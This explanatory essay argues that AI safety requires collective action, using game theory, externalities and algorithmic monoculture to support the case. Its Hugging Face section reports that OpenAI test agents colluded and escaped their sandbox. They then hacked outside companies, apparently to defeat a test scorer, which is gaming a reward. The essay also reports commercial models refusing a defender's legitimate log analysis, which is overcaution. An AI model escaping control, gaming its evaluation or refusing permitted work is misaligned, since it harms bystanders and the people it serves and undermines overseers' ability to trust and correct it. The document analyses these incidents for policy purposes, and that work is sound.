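# Why AI safety requires collective action, and what non-profits, standards bodies and governments can contribute

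## The claim, the actors and the basic ideas

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. Most of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems. Many researchers and some of the companies believe it cannot all be done there, because part of the danger depends on what every company does, and no single company can remove it. They therefore see non-profits, standards bodies and governments as necessary to AI safety.

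One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework that the American company behind the Claude models uses to manage catastrophic risks. If Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors have contained the risks of their most capable models, it commits to delaying its own models until they are at least as safe. It does not promise to delay if close competitors press ahead without such measures, citing "a collective action problem". Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

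### The argument

Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs like this.

1. Some of the harm from AI falls on people who neither build nor use the system in question, or arises in ways that builder and user cannot control.
2. A developer that takes more care than its rivals loses ground to them.
3. Much of what protects people from AI is a public good: it benefits those who paid nothing towards it as much as those who paid.
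4. Agreements among the companies do not reliably hold by themselves.

Therefore bodies outside the market have something necessary to add.

None of the four is true by definition, and each might hold only for some harms and some companies, but there is some support for each. According to a chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had hacked three outside organisations during tests, so harm to bystanders is no longer hypothetical. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, gives the usual explanation of why caution puts a company at a disadvantage. When it holds back, its rivals can release a better model and draw away customers, investors and the best researchers. An agreement to slow down faces a legal obstacle as well as the temptation to cheat. Holland & Knight's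 *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law may treat such a deal as a pact among competitors to restrict output.

Each premise contributes something different to the argument, as removing some of them shows. If a single company built all the world's AI, it would have no rivals to fear and nobody to make agreements with, but it would still spend too little on preventing harms it never had to pay for. If there were many companies, but every harm fell on a developer or its paying customers, and those customers could see the risk coming, competition would mostly favour safety because customers would choose the more careful firms.

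In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Competition therefore undermines safety to the extent that law and customers fail to make companies bear that cost.

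The final step also doesn't follow from the premises alone. If they are true, companies left to themselves will provide too little safety, but a particular outside body may still be unable to make up the shortfall, and a clumsy one could make matters worse. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risks to the public. The claim that outside bodies have "something necessary to add" therefore means that somebody has to fill a role, and whether existing institutions can fill it well is a further, empirical question.

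### What "requires" means

The claim that AI safety requires collective action means that individual effort is useful but insufficient. Ordinary commercial motives already produce a good deal of this effort, since a company that releases a dangerous product can expect to lose customers and reputation, and may face lawsuits. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper by Askell and colleagues, illustrates this with the example that nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes. Many of the people who run and staff AI companies also care how their products affect the world, apart from any concern for profit.

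Anthropic's conduct since it published its current policy is a useful test of the distinction. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, the company wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and human values and intentions. No incident had forced the delay, and no rival had agreed to do the same. The delay is consistent with the policy, in which the company says it would strongly consider pausing even where its formal commitments do not apply.

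So a developer can slow down alone, and the six weeks may well buy a safer model. What they cannot buy is a safer model from anybody else. By Amodei's own estimate the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks a real sacrifice and also limits how often anyone could repeat it. (Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. That is awkward for anyone who thinks investors always punish restraint, though one day's trading, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, is thin evidence of anything.)

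There is also the opposite risk, that a company moves from "our effort is not enough" to "our effort is pointless" and uses the second as an excuse for doing less. Anthropic relaxed its pledge because it feared a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, but it concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". The relaxation therefore rests on a forecast by a company that benefits from it, though the forecast may still be right.

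### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

The economic term "externality" recurs throughout the subject. It means a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A driver whose brakes fail at least chose the car, but a pedestrian in the road had no chance to refuse it or pay extra for a better one. Because the pedestrian is not a customer, the manufacturer would have too little reason to spend money on protecting her if the law did not hold it responsible. Companies also tend to provide too little of the benefits that go to people other than their customers.

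A public good is something that nobody can stop others from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Economists call such a good non-excludable and non-rivalrous. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who passes, and one more passer-by does not make it dimmer. De Neufville (2021) explains in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that private and group interests are usually easy to align when a supplier can limit a good to those who have paid for it. The supplier of a street lamp cannot limit its light to paying passers-by.

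Free-riding is enjoying a shared benefit without paying towards it. For example, a household might pay nothing into the fund for a street lamp but still use its light. It may do this without ill will, because its own contribution makes little difference to whether the lamp goes up, and the light will be free if it does. But its neighbours can reason the same way, so the street may stay dark even though every household would rather pay its share than go without the lamp.

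Safety work can benefit laboratories that did not pay for it. If one laboratory funds research into how to tell whether a model is dangerous and publishes the method, its rivals can use it immediately. Other kinds of protection depend on a single party. Sometimes the least careful party determines how safe everyone is, and sometimes one success by the most capable party is enough to protect everyone.

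### Three problems under one name

People who speak of a "collective action problem" in AI may mean any of three situations, which call for different kinds of help.

In the strict sense, a collective action problem is one in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating, even when it trusts the others to do their part. Factories along a river may all prefer clean water, yet each saves money by discharging its waste. Appeals and reassurance achieve little in such cases. The parties need different incentives, such as a fine, a liability rule or a condition of entry to the market, that make cooperation the better choice for each of them. Some collective action problems are better left unsolved. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which companies would like to end by agreement but which benefits their customers. Antitrust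 law exists partly to prevent such agreements, which is why it also hinders companies that want to cooperate on safety.

In an assurance problem, which looks similar from outside, each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, but not otherwise. The textbook example is the stag hunt. Hunters who work together can bring down a stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone goes hungry, so anyone who doubts his companions hunts a hare instead. None of the hunters wants to cheat, but they lack trustworthy information about one another. OpenAI described AI developers in roughly these terms in 2019, when it wrote that they are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that competitors will too.

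A convention problem is the mildest of the three. The parties gain from doing the same thing and only need to agree on what it is. OpenAI's example is the USB connector. A manufacturer that departs from the specification makes a plug that fits almost nothing. Agreeing on a rule is enough to solve this kind of problem, and the rule then needs little enforcement.

Misjudging the problem can lead to a remedy that fails. If the developers of the most advanced models face a collective action problem, better information about each other will not solve it on its own, because a company that learns for certain that its rivals have stopped has the most to gain by racing ahead. The opposite mistake, changing incentives when better information would have been enough, does less harm. Askell and colleagues observe that every adjustment that would solve the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective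 action problem, would also solve a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. The reverse is not true. Changing incentives therefore works in more cases, but it usually takes a law, and laws are slow and hard to write well.

Anthropic's case shows how blurred the line can be. The company calls its predicament a collective action problem, but its promise to match competitors' safety once they have proved it is what one would expect from a party to an assurance problem. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a similarly conditional remark to *Time* magazine by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Outsiders cannot easily check whether such a promise is sincere, because a company determined to race whatever happened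 could also make it, and the promise requires nothing of the company until its rivals meet the condition. The November delay did involve a sacrifice, so it is slight evidence in Anthropic's favour.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern theory goes back to the American economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless somebody compels them or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. Small groups have better prospects, because each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify the effort. Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI, so on Olson's reasoning they have a fair chance of organising themselves. The people their systems might harm are the kind of large group he expected to stay unorganised.

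In 2019 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, applied the theory to competition between AI companies. They also loosened the definition of a collective action problem. The philosopher Jon Elster, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, had required that each party be better off not cooperating whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party be better off not cooperating given what it expects the others to do. Under their definition, mutual distrust alone can create a collective action problem, so the stag hunt counts as one, which is one source of the confusion between the two.

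Two years later, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the literature, which was by then sizable. In its summary of their review, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute criticises most of this work for having little grounding in the wider social science of collective action. De Neufville and Baum also take a broader view of the subject, treating the choice of common technical platforms as a collective action problem alongside dangerous races. They group possible remedies into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned, and doubt that any one of them could deal with all the problems.

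### Who the actors are

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They hold most of the direct power. Each decides what to train and when, how long to test, and who gets access, but has no authority over its rivals. Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else, but their understanding is limited because the inner workings of neural networks are hard to interpret. A developer can be sincerely wrong about how safe its model is.

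Many other companies build products on top of these models. A bank, for instance, might turn one into an assistant for its customers. Such a company can restrict what its product does, add its own checks and change supplier, but it generally cannot inspect how the developer trained the model or repair a fault at the source. Individual users have even less power. They can choose, complain and leave, but they cannot judge a model's safety for themselves, so they cannot reward the developer that did the better job. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot judge the safety of aviation software.

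Non-profits can examine information that customers cannot see, on terms that the developer sets. In 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public would not otherwise have had this information from an independent source, and METR obtained it because Anthropic had invited it in. Outside testers also cannot block a model's release. Rodriguez, who works for 80,000 Hours, itself a non-profit concerned about AI, says that the people who tested OpenAI's Astra model told the company they could not tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

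Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring competitors and other experts together to write technical rules, but they have no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Manufacturers follow the USB specification because they would lose customers otherwise, whereas an AI developer may lose nothing by ignoring a safety standard unless a law or a large buyer requires it. In its policy, Anthropic nonetheless suggests that standards organisations and auditors might, for now, review developers' safety arguments on a voluntary basis. In the longer run, it would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers.

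Government agencies are the only actors here that can compel companies to act. Where a legislature has given them the power, they can demand documents, levy fines and keep a product off the market. Some agencies have no such power. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and develops ways to measure them, may depend on the developers' consent much as METR does. Even a strong regulator may be too strict or too lax if it cannot assess a system's risk, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. If antitrust law blocks an agreement among companies to slow down, a legislature can create an exemption, and Holland & Knight's lawyers count such legislation among the steps that may prove important.

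## Harms that developers and users cannot prevent alone

The first premise of the argument is that some harm from AI falls on people who neither build nor use the system, or arises in ways that its developers and users cannot control. In the first case, a developer may be able to prevent the harm but have too little reason to, because strangers suffer it. In the second, a developer may have strong reasons to prevent the harm but be unable to, because it depends on what other companies do. Changing a single company's incentives can solve the first problem but not the second, which ends only when several companies change.

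### What developers and users can do alone

Besides controlling training, testing and release, a developer can add safeguards such as filters and monitoring, which can be very effective. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into surrounding computer systems during the same kind of test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but even a much smaller reduction would show that the developer has a good deal of control.

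Users can check important answers, complain, or stop using a product. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose can call a pharmacist before taking the drug, and a business that uses AI to read invoices can have a clerk check a sample. This works well when users can recognise a mistake, are the ones harmed by it, and can switch to an alternative. Much of the everyday trouble with AI meets these conditions and does not require an international institution.

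### Quality that buyers cannot see

Safety is a hidden quality of an AI model, one that buyers cannot judge before they buy and sometimes cannot judge afterwards. Buyers learn about frequent, minor failures by observing them, but they learn very little about a rare, severe failure until it happens. The company may not know how safe its model is either, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company with inaccurate information about its own product will not invest as much in safety as its customers want.

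Publishing more information only partly helps, because a careless developer can release test results as reassuring as a careful one's. Buyers who cannot check the results have no reason to pay extra for the careful developer's work, so that developer needs someone else to vouch for it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, contains an example. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. The allegations are unproven, and the figures count losses of control, not successful attacks. If the figures are right, a customer comparing OpenAI with its rivals that autumn could have seen only about a third of the incidents, and the rest came out because a state was investigating.

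### Harm to bystanders

In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that investigators later found the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentary had blamed the car's vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

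Uber could have prevented this death on its own by leaving emergency braking on. The case still supports the premise because the harm was an externality, as in the Volkswagen example. The people who decided how much risk to run stood to gain from a smoother ride, while a stranger bore the risk.

### Harm that adds up

Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the Uber story as part of a broader criticism of how people classify AI risks. People usually divide these risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on one culprit or one faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third category, structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. They give the example of European railways before the First World War. Interlocking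 timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one disputed reading, this helped cause the war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended.

One can test whether a risk is structural by asking how much it would fall if one person or company behaved better. The danger from a pure accident or a pure case of misuse would drop sharply, while a structural risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

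No single developer or user can prevent the gradual loss of trust in online information. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this epistemic erosion, meaning that AI-generated content makes it harder to tell truth from fiction. The paper mentions a faked video of President Zelenskyy of Ukraine surrendering, whose makers a court could in principle punish. But thousands of machine-written product reviews, news summaries and travel guides, each harmless on its own and many of them accurate, also leave readers less sure whether a page reflects anyone's actual experience. If one developer labelled everything its models produced, readers would still meet unlabelled text from other models, so they could not conclude that a person had written a page without a label. The size of the effect is harder to establish than how it works, since people had reasons to distrust the internet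 before language models existed.

The word "structural" also has a drawback, which the researcher Rohin Shah describes in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. It suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong, whereas calling something an accident can still assign blame, as it does to Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. The Uber case supports his point, because the commercial pressures were real but specific engineers switched off the brake. The label is best kept for harms that would remain even if the people nearest to them had behaved well.

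### Harm from interaction

Some harms arise only from the combined effects of several systems, or of several users of the same system. One example is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a uniform crop, and the familiar worry is that a sudden shock will make every copy of the algorithm fail at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can also do harm without any shock, even when it is more accurate than the method it replaces.

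In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can have its own staff draw up the list, with mistakes that are independent of the other firm's, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate list, because better candidates are then left over. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rather use whatever the other does, even though both would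 hire better people if neither used it.

This happens because firms that share a list lose the benefit of a second opinion. When both firms use the algorithm, the one choosing second usually has to settle for the algorithm's runner-up. With its own list, it would often get its own first choice, picked on fresh evidence. This independence is worth more than the algorithm if the algorithm is no better than the staff, and less if the algorithm is perfect. At some level of accuracy in between, a firm whose rival has already adopted the algorithm would do equally well with either method. By the second condition, it would do better than that if both firms relied on staff. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this level, both firms adopt it and both do worse than if they had relied on staff.

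In an illustrative example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, two firms hire from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Each firm can have either its staff or a shared algorithm rank the candidates. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, in which each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The staff then put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. If both firms rely on staff, each hires someone worth 1.241 on average, compared with 1.236 if both use the algorithm. If only one firm uses the algorithm, it gets 1.277 and the other gets 1.229. Each firm therefore does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms end up worse off although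 neither has been careless.

The loss in this example is small, at under half of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) contains a more general result that is also reassuring. It gives an upper bound on how much value a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there seems "to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

However, these models define overall welfare as the quality of the people hired, which is not what concerns a rejected applicant. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that someone who applies to several providers may have something closer to a single chance if the providers' models make similar mistakes. Suppose that each of five employers wrongly rejects a fifth of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they share a tool, all five will reject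 the same one in five. Buying from different suppliers does not fully solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often different models agree on an answer when both are wrong, and simulated a labour market in which firms screen applicants with the same model or with different ones. In the simulation, some applicants were rejected by every model.

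Separate AI systems can also affect one another directly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the joint failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, into three types: miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims get in each other's way; conflict; and collusion, where agents cooperate at other people's expense. One of its case studies is algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market. When rival filling stations use software to set prices, the programs can settle on high prices without any owner having agreed to fix them. Each owner can test their own program and find that it works as intended, but the collusion exists only between the programs, and the owner has no access to a competitor's.

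### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on those models got out of the isolated environment OpenAI had built for the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The worst of the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July.

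OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly joined in.

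Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. Judging by their logged reasoning, they appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without solving the tasks. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat. Hugging Face's investigators, who had only the traces on their own side, believed that the attacker wanted the benchmark's models, datasets and solutions.

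Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to change their access tokens as a precaution. The agents also broke into a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into an account on another service. They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own internal systems.

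None of the outsiders had agreed to take part in a test. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful AI supplier, because OpenAI was its customer.

OpenAI, however, could probably have prevented the attack. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The company had not applied its safeguards for public products to these tests. It reports that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face might also have found and fixed its own weaknesses beforehand, as it did afterwards, but it had far less warning. Although the case is good evidence that AI can harm bystanders, it does little to show that developers cannot prevent such harm themselves.

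OpenAI cannot make Hugging Face safe just by improving its own practices. Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, though these include faked results as well as break-outs. When California sued OpenAI, a company spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. He meant this as a defence, but it also means that the security of a company in Hugging Face's position depends on the internal practices of every one of those laboratories.

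The two companies also lacked information they needed at the time. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without being able to name the attacker. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, and discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

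The attack was also a case of harm from interaction between agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have understated the danger. OpenAI could have studied these agents together because all of them were its own. If they had come from several companies, nobody would have had all of them to study.

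### Three borderline cases

A chatbot that gives one user bad advice is, for the most part, an ordinary defective product. The developer can train and test for better answers, the user can often check them, and the harm falls on someone who chose to use the system. But users have trouble judging a chatbot's overall quality because they see only their own conversations, while the company can see patterns across a great many. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Associated Press). At least eight states had sued the company over its chatbot by November 2026. The suits also allege harm to people other than users, claiming that the chatbot coached people to hurt or kill others.

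Bias in hiring tools is partly a problem for each developer and partly a collective one. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations, whose names and graduation dates were varied to signal race, sex and age. Post-training made the models better at recognising relevant skills but 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, with eight of the ten shifting in that direction. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent, and reached 21.7 per cent in the worst-affected demographic group.

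Some of that rise reflects better agreement about who is suited to a job, which employers are paying for, but they are not paying for the shared bias against age. A developer can measure and reduce the bias in its own model, but it cannot tell from its own tests whether the people it rejects would be accepted elsewhere. Bone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of human hiring, in which employers were on average 2.1 per cent less likely to call back black applicants but differed greatly from one another. Someone treated unfairly by one firm might therefore do better at the next. Their ten models were small enough to run on a single processor, and the exclusion rates may differ for the commercial tools that employers use.

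The third case is a model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Here the boundary depends on timing. Before release the matter is entirely in the developer's hands, because it can simply keep the weights to itself. After release it can no longer monitor use, enforce safeguards or recall the model. (A release can also undo the restraint of other developers.)

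Hugging Face's experience complicates the case for keeping weights private. When its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender handling malicious code from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. But it shows that when a developer decides alone whether to release weights, the decision also affects defenders and future victims who have no part in it.

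### Would liability or better products be enough?

One reply is that the law should simply make developers pay for the harm they cause. If OpenAI bore the full cost of an attack like the one in July, it would have a strong reason to watch its tests more closely. The reply is persuasive in that case because the victim is known, the logs record what happened, and OpenAI has accepted that its agents were responsible. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law non-profit sued the company in September. California followed in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants the court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court has ruled yet. Liability could also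 cover the Uber crash and much of the bad advice chatbots give, and it would give buyers some protection even when they cannot judge what they are buying.

A lawsuit needs a defendant, an injury and a link between the two. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI came forward, and an attacker using a downloaded model would have no reason to come forward. No single defendant's contribution to the decline of trust in online information is large enough to measure. As Grey and Segerie put it, responsibility becomes "diffuse across many actors and systems". In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each firm has picked the most accurate method available to it, which is what a court would want it to do. An older applicant might win an age discrimination case against one employer, but the other employers' rejections give her no further claim against it.

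Better products would solve some of these problems and create others. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the loss comes from a hiring algorithm that is only somewhat better than human staff. A perfect algorithm would remove the loss, since the firms would then hire the two best candidates. The post-training that Bone and colleagues studied improved each model's judgement but also spread a common bias among the models. A company that tests only its own product cannot notice that the bias is shared.

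Liability also depends on outside bodies. Legislatures and courts make the rules, and in California a public official demanded the records. So anyone who thinks liability law is enough already accepts that developers and users cannot do everything alone, and disagrees only about which outside body should step in.

| Issue | Who can act alone | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to one user | The developer, by training and testing; the user, by checking | Patterns that only the company can see |
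| Hidden quality | The developer, by testing and publishing results | Buyers cannot tell honest results from empty reassurance |
| Harm to bystanders | The developer, if it has enough reason to take care | Bystanders have no say, and other developers can still harm them |
| Loss of trust in online information | Nobody, beyond a small share | Almost all of it |
| Many firms relying on the same or similar models | Each developer, for the bias in its own model | Applicants whom every firm rejects; the loss of independent second opinions |
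| Agents of different companies acting together | Each company, for its own agents | Failures that appear only when the agents meet |
| Downloadable weights | The developer, before release | Misuse after release, and defenders' need for such models |

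## Why competition can punish caution

The second premise of the argument is that a developer that takes more care than its rivals loses ground to them. Even if that is true, how much developers could achieve by trusting one another depends on whether they themselves would suffer in a disaster, as a simple example with two companies shows.

### Careful or rushed

Companies A and B are building the same kind of AI system, and each can either be careful or rush. Each cell of the table shows A's profit first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

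| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by rushing and only 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 1 by rushing too and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a collective action problem in the strict sense, because both rush and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by being careful.

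Now suppose that whenever anyone rushes, there is a risk of a disaster that hurts both companies, and that this risk lowers each company's payoff by 2 on average.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A rushes | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 rather than 2), but still does better by rushing if B rushes (−1 rather than −2). The shared disaster has therefore turned the collective action problem into an assurance problem, with one stable outcome where both companies are careful and another where both rush. These outcomes are stable because neither company can gain by changing its choice alone.

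How much assurance A needs depends on the size of the disaster. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, care is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) to A and rushing is worth 2p − (1 − p), so care is better when p is above one half. If the disaster causes a loss of d instead of 2, care is better when p is above 1/d. With a loss of 10, A needs only to think B is more than 10 per cent likely to be careful. With a loss below 1, rushing is better for A even if B is certain to be careful.

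These differences affect the remedy. A fine of more than 1 for rushing would make care the better choice in both tables. Without the disaster cost, both companies would go back to rushing once the fine ended. With the disaster cost, they would have no reason to go back, so a temporary rule could have a lasting effect. Trustworthy evidence that B is being careful could even make the fine unnecessary, which is one reason for having outside evaluators. But evaluators could also find that B is rushing, which would give A a good reason to rush.

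All this assumes that the disaster would harm the companies themselves. If it would harm only bystanders and the companies do not care about them, the first table still describes the companies' choices.

### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a shared catastrophe does not restrain competitors in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In his model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins winner and loser alike. A catastrophe would harm a player equally whether it deploys first or waits for its rival to do so, so that harm does not affect its decision. Players therefore deploy even when they expect doing so to leave them worse off overall. The worse the catastrophe, the wider the range of conditions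 in which they deploy at an expected loss.

The second table shows the same effect on a small scale. When B rushes, A loses 2 from the disaster whatever it does. Even if that loss were 2,000, A would still be better off by 1 from rushing.

Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. That condition holds in the second table, where the loss is 2 and rushing alone would otherwise gain a company only 1. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues study players who have not yet started to race, while he assumes the race is under way and each player expects the other to keep racing, which means setting p to zero in the table.

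The cancellation also depends on Tan's assumption that one rusher is as dangerous as two. If each rusher instead added 2 to the disaster cost, then when B rushes, A would get −2 by being careful and −3 by rushing. Care would be better for A whatever B did, so there would be no dilemma. Tan's assumption is reasonable if a rival is certain to build the same dangerous system a few weeks later. It is less reasonable for accidents like the break-ins during testing that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed, because each careless laboratory adds accidents of its own.

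### The first-mover advantage and the five factors

The 4 in the tables, the reward for rushing alone, depends on Askell and colleagues' assumption that AI developers gain at least moderately from being first. The first company to offer a new kind of system may be able to patent it or keep its methods secret, and its customers may find it inconvenient to switch later. It can also acquire scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do.

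Careful development takes time and money for testing and research. It can also require a company to make a product less capable, such as by limiting a self-driving car's speed, or to give up a lucrative product altogether. If one company cuts safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its competitors' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut too. Once they all have, they are roughly where they started, but with riskier systems. In the worst case, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth anything.

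Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to one quantity in the two-company example.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to be careful | p rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | The 3 rises |
| Low exposure | A company loses little by being careful alone | The 0 rises |
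| Low advantage | A company gains little by rushing alone | The 4 falls |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both rush | The 1 falls |

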